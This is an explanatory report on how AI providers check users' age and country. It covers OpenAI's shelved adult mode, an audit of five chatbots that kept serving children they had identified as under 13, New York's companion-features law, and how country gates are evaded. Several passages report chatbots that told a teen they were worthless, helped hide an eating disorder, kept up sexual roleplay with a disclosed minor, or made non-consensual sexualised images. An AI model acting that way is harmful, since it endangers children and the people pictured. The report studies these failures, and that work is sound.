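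Most of what is known about the following months comes from Wall Street Journal and Financial Times reports, which other outlets summarised. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays the Journal's account. Altman had not warned his staff about the announcement, which came hours after OpenAI introduced an advisory council on wellbeing. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan. They expected minors to get in and feared that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, adds from the same report that the advisers were "furious". OpenAI had already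 told them it meant to go ahead.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age prediction had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would have been misclassified. In the ordinary version of ChatGPT, a minor classified as an adult goes without some extra protections. With adult mode, the same mistake could have let a child have sexual conversations with the chatbot.

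Both figures are uncertain. OpenAI cannot count its under-18 users exactly, because some have given a false age. Others have given their real age and receive the teen version whatever the software predicts, so fewer than 12 million might have been able to open adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, describes the error rate of about 10% as the share of users the software could misclassify, which is different from the share of minors it misses.

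It is also hard to judge whether 12% is a normal rate. It is far lower than the share of 15-year-olds who passed the facial gate for over-16s in the Australian trial, but that test used different evidence and concentrated on people near the age limit. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* notes that NIST's evaluation covers only facial software, so it provides no comparison either. A stricter threshold would have reduced the 12% but wrongly flagged more adults as minors. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users a week, each additional percentage point of adults flagged would mean 8 million more people.

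Checking the documents of everyone who wanted adult mode could have kept out many of the minors whom age prediction missed, but accounts differ on whether OpenAI planned to do this. The Next Web describes an approach based on prediction instead of firm identity checks, while The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions code in the ChatGPT app for verifying that users were 18 or over.

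Even perfect age checks would have left other problems unsolved. The advisers' concern about emotional dependence applied to adults too. According to The Next Web, engineers found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios, including incest, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

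OpenAI postponed the feature in early March 2026, and on March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, adds that people inside the company had discussed abandoning the project. On September 6, 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content for adults, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

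## What changes once a user is known to be a minor?

A service can correctly identify a user as a child and still give them the same answers as everyone else. Knowing the age helps only if the company acts on it, for example by closing the account, moving it to another version or stopping the chatbot from behaving in certain ways.

### Chatbots that recognised children and kept talking

Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested what five popular chatbots did when a user appeared to be a young child. They chose ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity, partly because anyone could use them without an account. All five companies' privacy policies barred children under 13, although Google allowed parent-supervised accounts.

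The researchers knew of no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots, so they wrote messages from imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some messages gave the child's age, birthday or school year. Others only hinted at the child's age, for example by mentioning Peppa Pig or asking for help with a sum about dimes and pennies. Between December 2025 and January 2026, a program typed these messages into the chatbots' websites. After each message, it asked how old the chatbot thought the user was, and at the end it asked for a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still answer.

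Some conversations had a single clue, while others had six hints followed by five disclosures. The researchers ran each conversation three times and added conversations with messages typical of teenagers and adults, for a total of 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges. The table shows how often the chatbots correctly judged a simulated child to be under 13.

| Simulated age | After one disclosure | After one hint | After six hints |
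|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

After six hints, the chatbots recognised 10 of the 15 simulated 5-year-olds but only 1 of the 15 simulated 11-year-olds. An 11-year-old who spells correctly and asks about cells for a science project is hard to tell from a 13-year-old, who is allowed to use the service.

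No chatbot blocked a user in any of the 720 experiments with simulated children, even when it had just estimated that the user was under 13. In two experiments a chatbot suggested that the child talk to a trusted adult, but neither reply mentioned a parent's consent.

Figueira and colleagues suspect the chatbots of "willful ignorance" about users' ages. The chatbots guessed an age more readily when the hints pointed to a teenager or an adult. Meta AI used emojis and slang with simulated children from the start, yet estimated that the 5-year-olds were over 20 until they disclosed their age. There are other possible explanations. A company might train its model not to guess ages in order to protect privacy, and a model can copy a user's style without inferring their age. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly calculated that a user born in July 2020 was 5 but then insisted that the user was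 16, which looks more like bad arithmetic than evasion.

A response to young children would have been easy to build. The researchers gave one of Google's Gemini models written instructions to track the user's likely age and, once confident that the user was under 13, to suggest talking to a parent and end the chat. It did so in 59 of 60 experiments with a single disclosure. It rarely acted on weak evidence. With a single hint, it ended the chat this way in only 6 of 72 experiments, all 6 with 5-year-olds.

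The audit's test messages were based on school curricula, and real children may not write that way. Its longest conversation had only 23 exchanges. The program was never logged in, so the companies had no account to close. A child blocked in one browser window could open another, as the program did for every experiment. The results also don't show how well OpenAI's age prediction works, because it applies only to accounts. Common Sense Media's later test did use accounts, and none of them moved to the teen version.

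The researchers also did not test whether the chatbots gave safer answers to dangerous questions. If a chatbot had kept talking to a 9-year-old but refused to discuss methods of self-harm, the audit would still have recorded that it did not block the child.

Figueira and colleagues also argue that a child who types their age into a chatbot gives the company the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA. The US Federal Trade Commission is more cautious, advising in its guidance that an operator may have actual knowledge when a child announces her age "under certain circumstances". The researchers ask regulators to clarify the point for chatbots. Until regulators do, companies can argue that a sentence in a chat is different from a birth date on a sign-up form.

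### Meta's written rules

Meta's own rules permitted its chatbots to behave harmfully towards users known to be minors. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the chatbots could acceptably say. The document allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. In one sample prompt, the user mentioned still being in high school, so the permission covered users who had indicated that they were minors. The rules did forbid chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

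Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. The document doesn't show how often children had such conversations. But a more accurate age check would not have protected a teenager from them, because Meta's rules allowed them even when the user was known to be a minor.

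Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. It also limited the characters that teenagers could talk to. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to all AI characters until it had a new version ready, but could keep using its general assistant. The restriction applied to users who had given a teenager's birth date and to those whom Meta's age prediction identified as teenagers.

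### A separate version for teenagers

OpenAI kept teenagers on its service but changed what they get. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026), ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode when a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment. Study Mode guides them through a problem with questions instead of simply giving the answer, and parents or teenagers can set hours when it is on by default. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can also set quiet hours and receive notifications in a limited number of high-risk situations, including some related to eating disorders.

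Other changes affect the conversation itself. OpenAI applies stricter protections around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content. Its guidelines for users under 18 already ruled out romantic or sexual roleplay. They now also direct ChatGPT not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take breaks and warns them against uploading private images.

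This approach lets a 16-year-old keep using ChatGPT for algebra, but it works only if the model follows the guidelines over long and varied conversations. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of its models' answers to difficult prompts from simulated teenagers, but its announcement contains no figures on how much harm the new protections prevent. In an October 2026 audit, Common Sense Media called the product an "unacceptable risk" to young users.

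### Ending open-ended chat

Character.AI, whose chatbot Megan Garcia's son had used, has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters since November 25, 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service. These conversations had made the service popular. It offers more than 10 million characters made by its users, and a person can chat with any number of them. The company announced the ban about four weeks before it took effect and limited minors' daily chat time in the meantime.

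Banning minors from chatting with characters is simpler than applying guidelines, because the company does not have to predict whether a character will turn sexual or claim to be hurt when the user leaves. But the ban gives teenagers more reason to enter a false birth date, since those who tell the truth lose the main feature of the service. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the company's enforcement as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in, some of it from the characters and conversations they share on TikTok. Minors who get in with a false birth date receive the adult service.

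The ban also removes conversations that some teenagers valued. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit discussions among parents and teenagers. Teenagers mentioned benefits of AI companions more often than parents did (40% versus 30%), and they named emotional support and companionship most often. The discussions also included reports of serious harm. One teenager used a chatbot as a therapist, and it told them they were worthless. Another chatbot gave a child ways to hide an eating disorder.

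*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, including what teenagers wrote about such restrictions. Some writers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One argued that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, for creative writing and to get through hard times. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Several wanted time to adjust, or an alternative, before access ended.

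Some users also objected to the age check. One stopped using a service after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan, because they feared that hackers could identify them. Another user told a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, but it continued to use sexual language and describe unwanted physical contact.

The posts also contain evidence against keeping access. Other users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, and one had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. For someone who copes mainly through a chatbot, continued use may deepen their dependence, but a sudden ban may leave them without support. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore recommend that companies provide technical and emotional support for people who are leaving.

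These accounts come only from people who chose to post on Reddit. The researchers used a language model to judge which posts teenagers had probably written, and they could not verify anyone's age. The study can show what kinds of loss teenagers describe after a ban, but not how common those losses are or whether teenagers as a group are better or worse off.

### New York's list of forbidden features

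New York has enacted its own restrictions, which are more specific than a ban on companion apps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate bill S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Despite the title, this definition is broad enough to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Character.AI.

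The Act exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts systems offered only for customer service, research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements, if they cannot respond on other subjects. A general chatbot would not be exempt just because a student used it for research.

Companies may not provide minors with a system that has any of these twelve "unsafe" features:

- suggestions that the system is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
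- claims to have a personal or professional relationship with the user, or to be an authority figure
- personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
- use of personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago
- deception of minors about the system's mechanical and non-sentient nature
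- other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, which the attorney general may add by regulation
- content that promotes or assists suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouragement to keep conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid professional or adult help
- attempts to increase engagement that override the system's safety measures
- sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material

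Under the list, an age gate that identifies a minor triggers detailed controls on the chatbot's behaviour. Most of the items concern the relationship a chatbot builds with a user, which a filter for dangerous topics could easily miss. For example, a chatbot could tell a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands them without using any forbidden words.

### Users whose age the company does not know

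The Act's treatment of unverified users may matter more in practice than any single item on the list. A company may offer the listed features to a user in New York only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor and has no actual knowledge that they are one. If it has not checked, it must leave the features out. This reverses the incentive under COPPA, where a company can benefit from not knowing a user's age.

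Until the state's detailed rules on age assurance are in force, companies must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They may accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not require a government identity document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. The Act does not specify whether predicting age from account data would be enough.

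A company could avoid checking adults' ages by removing the listed features for everyone in New York, but it would lose some commercially useful ones, such as remembering personal details between sessions. Most companies will probably prefer to check. They will also need to know where their users are, because the Act does not apply to people physically outside the state.

The Act does not settle what happens when a compliant age check wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the company may be able to argue that it is not liable because it had no actual knowledge of the user's age. If that argument succeeds, the minor could receive every feature on the list without the company breaking this law.

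Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A court may impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, order the company to give up profits, and require it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If each affected minor counted as one, penalties for 1,000 minors could reach $25 million, and the total could be far higher if each message counted.

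### Objections and revisions

Business groups called New York's law on minors' use of AI chatbots unconstitutionally vague and too broad (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*). Tech:NYC, an industry group, told AFP that protecting children should not mean "cutting them off from tools that help them learn" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*). But Common Sense Media called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

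The Business Council, a New York employers' association, had raised more detailed objections in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that adults would have to pass an age check before using ordinary chatbot functions, and that poorer students who rely on AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most. It also feared that a tutoring program could break the ban on personal opinions by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer".

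Some of its other complaints concerned provisions that legislators later dropped. The original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from referring to themselves as "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people bring their own lawsuits. If a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. The final version omits these provisions and no longer names model developers among the parties responsible for compliance.

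The objection that the Act is vague still has force. It does not define "flattery", "sycophancy" or "personal opinions", as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News published as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A company worried about penalties might make its chatbot unhelpfully cold or block minors from using it.

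The limit on memory prevents a chatbot from using a teenager's past confessions to deepen their attachment to it. But the limit may also prevent the chatbot from taking account of suicidal thoughts the teenager mentioned the day before, because the text contains no exception for using such information to protect them.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when it enacted a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News. This gives companies more freedom in how they design a chatbot for teenagers, but the result depends on the quality of the assessment and the audit.

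### Flattery and the line at 18

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. New York's original bill would have banned it only where a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. The final version bans it outright for minors, so a chatbot that praises a 17-year-old's bad business plan could break the law even if nobody is in danger.

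Once an adult passes the age check, the Act no longer restricts flattery in their conversations or any of the other features on the list, including encouragement to withdraw from friends or avoid professional help. New York's earlier companion law protects adults in part. As The Indian Express explains, it requires companion services to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. But it contains no general ban on sycophancy, and it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship.

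Adults who have not passed an age check get the more restricted version by default, so they lose its protection from flattery when they prove their age. A user who turns 18 and verifies it may get a more flattering chatbot than before, although an 18-year-old who is becoming convinced of a delusion may need honest disagreement as much as a 17-year-old does.

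## How far does a country gate keep a system where it was released?

A country gate does not keep a system within the countries on the provider's list. By August 2023, scientists in China appeared to be using ChatGPT more than scientists in countries where it was legal. In 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150 million exchanges with Claude to one Chinese company. Measuring how much use a gate prevents is much harder, because researchers can rarely observe the same country with and without one.

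### What a provider can observe

A provider infers a user's country from signals that usually match the user's location, most commonly the network address of the connection. Many companies and private users connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country.

| Signal | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | Travel, a foreign office network or a VPN can change it |
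| Payment method | The country of the bank or card issuer | Migrants keep old cards, and relatives or employers pay for other people |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People often keep a number after they move |
| App-store region | The country set in the user's store account | The setting may date from before a move |
| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Staff may live anywhere and use the system for anything |

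These mismatches affect people who are not trying to evade a country gate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may lose access while travelling, and that the error can persist on their device after they return home. OpenAI also blocks people who use a payment method from an unsupported country. A Chinese student in Canada who paid with a Chinese bank card could therefore lose access, even though ChatGPT is available in Canada.

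Stricter checks can introduce new errors. In October 2026, The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reported a complaint from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He said Anthropic suspended his account immediately after he used his Russian passport for an identity check. The Insider could not establish the reason, but if it was the passport, Anthropic had treated his nationality as his location.

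Language is also weak evidence of where a user is. An AI specialist quoted in Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* said that Anthropic looks for Russian comments in program code, but Russian speakers also write code in Berlin and Tel Aviv. A provider can combine several weak signals to be more certain of a user's location, but it still has to choose between admitting more people in unsupported countries and refusing more people who are allowed to use the system.

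Users get around all of these checks, and some businesses sell access to people who cannot get it directly.

### OpenAI's cut-off of July 2024

A provider may also enforce its list loosely. Until July 2024, OpenAI apparently served developers in China and other unsupported countries through its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies build the model into their own software. In June, OpenAI told users in China by email that it would block this traffic from July 9.

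Engadget's *OpenAI will block people in China from using its services* reported that the company had never taken such action before. But *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, citing the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, says OpenAI had enforced the rule lightly, blocking some requests when it detected an attempt to hide their origin. On either account, the published list poorly reflected where people were using the models.

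According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, no government had ordered the change, and it was probably a precaution while the US government was trying to limit Chinese access to American technology.

Chinese competitors immediately tried to win over the developers. Baidu offered them 50 million free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and Zhipu AI matched the offer. This is an example of *displacement*, in which refused users move to another service or return to the same one by another route. Customers in Hong Kong could also take the second path, because Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models there through its Azure cloud service, although OpenAI itself did not support Hong Kong. When two companies sell the same model, people can get it anywhere that either company allows.

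### Companies owned from unsupported countries

A location check also doesn't show who owns a company. A Chinese firm can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, a supported country, and the staff there can connect locally and pay through a local bank. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to obtain American technology.

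On September 4, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on organisations controlled from unsupported regions through their ownership, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that such companies would use Claude to improve competing models.

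A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the ban the first formal public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Ownership is a better proxy than location for what worries Anthropic, but it is still imperfect. The rule excludes a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that wants Claude to draft invoices, and it admits an independent Singapore firm that does sensitive work for a Chinese client. It also depends on customers disclosing who they are, and a company determined to evade the rule will not.

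### ChatGPT in scientific papers

The best measurement of use in unsupported countries comes from scientific writing. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used these words to look for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review.

Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to distinguish the two versions. They then ran it on preprints in biomedicine and in fields such as computing and physics. The software wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release as polished by ChatGPT, and its errors were no more frequent overall for countries without legal access to ChatGPT.

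By August 2023, the detector flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's launch, adjusting for subject and month, estimated use in countries without legal access was 7.9 percentage points higher for biomedical preprints and 2.2 points higher for the others. The gap had appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

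The first ten weeks after the launch are more informative about ChatGPT itself, because it had no major public rival then. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in those weeks, so the country gate had not visibly reduced use. These estimates were less precise, however, because there were fewer papers.

These results do not show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the gate. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language have more reason to want help, so use in China might have been even higher if access had been legal. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no difference between countries with and without legal access in the first weeks, and slightly higher use in those without it afterwards. This comparison only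 partly addresses the problem, because demand may also differ between China and other countries in the group, such as South Korea. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the findings are mostly about China.

The measure is indirect too. It detects polished abstracts, so it misses scientists who used ChatGPT only for code. It may also count authors who used another model, or Chinese authors whose abstracts were polished by an editing firm in a permitted country. The study is good evidence that many scientists got past the gate, but scientists may be more able and more motivated than most people to get around a restriction, so its percentages are not a reliable estimate for the general population.

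### Italy during the 2023 suspension

OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data from the EU to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Google's index of searches about VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points above that estimate on the first working day after the block began, and about 21 points above it on average over the working week. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by roughly 9%.

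Many Italians evidently looked for a way to regain access, but an index of searches does not measure how many succeeded, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use. They point out that many employers prohibit VPNs on work devices, so the gate may have been more effective in offices than at home.

The suspension should have had no effect on programmers' work if they had all kept easy access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website for sharing code, over four working days before and after the suspension. Output in Italy did not change significantly overall, though Italian programmers marked fewer reported problems as solved. In the first two working days, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because they stopped losing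 time to ChatGPT's faulty code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of their paper that this one replaced, had reported that one measure of output fell by about half for two days.

A separate study of software developers, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after ChatGPT was suspended. It also reports that VPN searches rose, then returned to their earlier level once the suspension ended. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT, the measured fall would understate the effect of losing it.

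The two studies disagree about whether losing ChatGPT made programmers less productive. Both found some effect, which suggests that the block interrupted use for at least some people. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout, so some programmers may have used that instead.

### Misuse from unsupported countries

Using ChatGPT to polish an abstract or fix a program is evidence of access but does no obvious harm. Providers' misuse reports describe people with worse intentions.

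OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) attributed some of its ten cases to users who were probably in China. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that likely originated in China and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The other generated comments and cartoons against US tariffs.

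Most of the campaign posts that OpenAI found had drawn little or no visible response, and OpenAI saw no evidence that they had spread beyond a single platform. The country gate failed to keep these people out, but the campaigns are weak evidence that its failure changed American opinion.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more serious case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The country gate had failed to exclude the user, and the refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but apparently did not prevent the campaign.

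Anthropic's largest reported cases concern *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

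In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had been responsible for another 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives Anthropic's new figure for Alibaba as more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, so a provider that counted only users from unsupported countries would badly underestimate this kind of leakage. Alibaba is also one of the companies the 2025 ownership rule was likely to affect.

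Some people may have received Claude's answers without trying to. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. The accounts Moonshot used appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

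All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded, according to Inc. Russia. American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, though the US government has its own interest in the dispute.

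The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of access. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a prediction, and Anthropic's exchange counts do not show how much the copying improved the Chinese models or whether anyone has used one to cause such damage.

### What a perfect location check would leave

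Even if a provider knew exactly where every user was and who employed them, the things people make with the system would still cross borders. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. It also describes a network of fake law firms that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud, including Americans. The victims did not need to use ChatGPT themselves. For the same reason, a geoblock on image editing in Grok, xAI's chatbot, cannot keep out images people make in other countries.

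The romance scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. A country gate in Indonesia would not have protected any of the targets. To stop the scam, OpenAI had to recognise what the accounts were doing and ban them.

A perfect check would also do nothing about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model without an account that a provider could refuse. The Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister belonged to a larger programme that ran mostly Chinese models on its own computers. OpenAI had already reported in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that malicious users increasingly combined several models. If ChatGPT refuses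 such users, they may continue with a worse tool.

Every permitted country contains fraudsters and people in crisis. OpenAI's 2025 cases included comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and a job scam probably based in Cambodia. Excluding China, Russia and Iran does not stop either operation, or protect a lonely user in Ohio whose chatbot encourages a delusion.

### The case for country gates

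A gate that some people can get past is still useful if doing so takes time or money. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that restrictions may discourage casual users even when they fail to stop professionals. A company has more to lose than an individual, since it cannot safely build a product on access that may be cut off. The Chinese start-ups that lost OpenAI's API in 2024 had a strong reason to switch to a domestic model, even if some could have regained access.

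Providers can make a country gate harder to get around at any time, even for people who have long bypassed it and come to depend on the service. In October 2026, Russian subscribers who had paid $200 a month for Claude, some for more than a year, suddenly lost their accounts, according to Inc. Russia. It also reported that many users were moving to OpenAI, which does not support Russia either.

The burden of a country gate may fall on the wrong people. A schoolteacher in an unsupported country is more likely to give up than a laboratory that can manage thousands of accounts, so the users who remain may be more determined and more dangerous than those the gate turned away. But even well-funded companies respond to difficulty. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found the defences too hard to overcome and turned to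 an older model. Those defences protected the model rather than checking users' countries, so the case is stronger evidence for making misuse difficult than for country gates.

Country gates also help companies comply with sanctions, even if some people get through. Where the law has gaps, the company's own rules may be the main barrier. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that US export controls did not cover unauthorized large-scale distillation. Anthropic could still ban the accounts involved without first proving that each one had caused harm, because its terms exclude China.

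A government can enforce its own law with an imperfect country gate if the provider loses something by staying out. In April 2023, for example, OpenAI could no longer serve Italy openly, even though some people there probably kept using ChatGPT.

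## What happened when Grok's image editing was restricted by country?

In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok, partly by country. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok would still make sexualised images of people, even when users told it those people had not consented. A country gate is poorly suited to this kind of harm because the company checks the user's location, while the victim is usually the person in the photograph.

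### The edit button and the first restrictions

People can use Grok on X (formerly Twitter) or through a separate app and website. Just before Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture on the platform, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, relaying the news agency AFP. A user could pick a stranger's holiday photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Use surged on December 29, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate.

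By January 3, people were complaining that Grok had undressed women and children in images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes posts for that account, so the admission is weaker evidence than a company statement. According to a timeline by Futurism, some users then began putting women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in swastika bikinis. A filter that checked only for nudity would have missed those pictures.

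On January 9, X limited the editing feature to paying users. Subscribers could still use it to undress people in images, and Futurism notes that the web version of Grok still produced graphic sexual images for free. On January 14, X added restrictions on the images themselves, and one of these restrictions depended on the user's country.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on the whole of Grok, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The Philippines also blocked it, and all three countries later lifted their blocks. The blocks stopped every use of the chatbot within each country, including help with algebra, but users elsewhere could still edit photographs of Indonesians. They may have mattered more as pressure on the company, like Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT.

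### What X had assessed beforehand

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or very closely connected to it.

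The reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a low risk, because X considered its controls adequate. On protecting minors, they dealt mostly with age assurance and children's access to the platform. Neither helps when an adult edits a photograph of a child, who may not even have an account.

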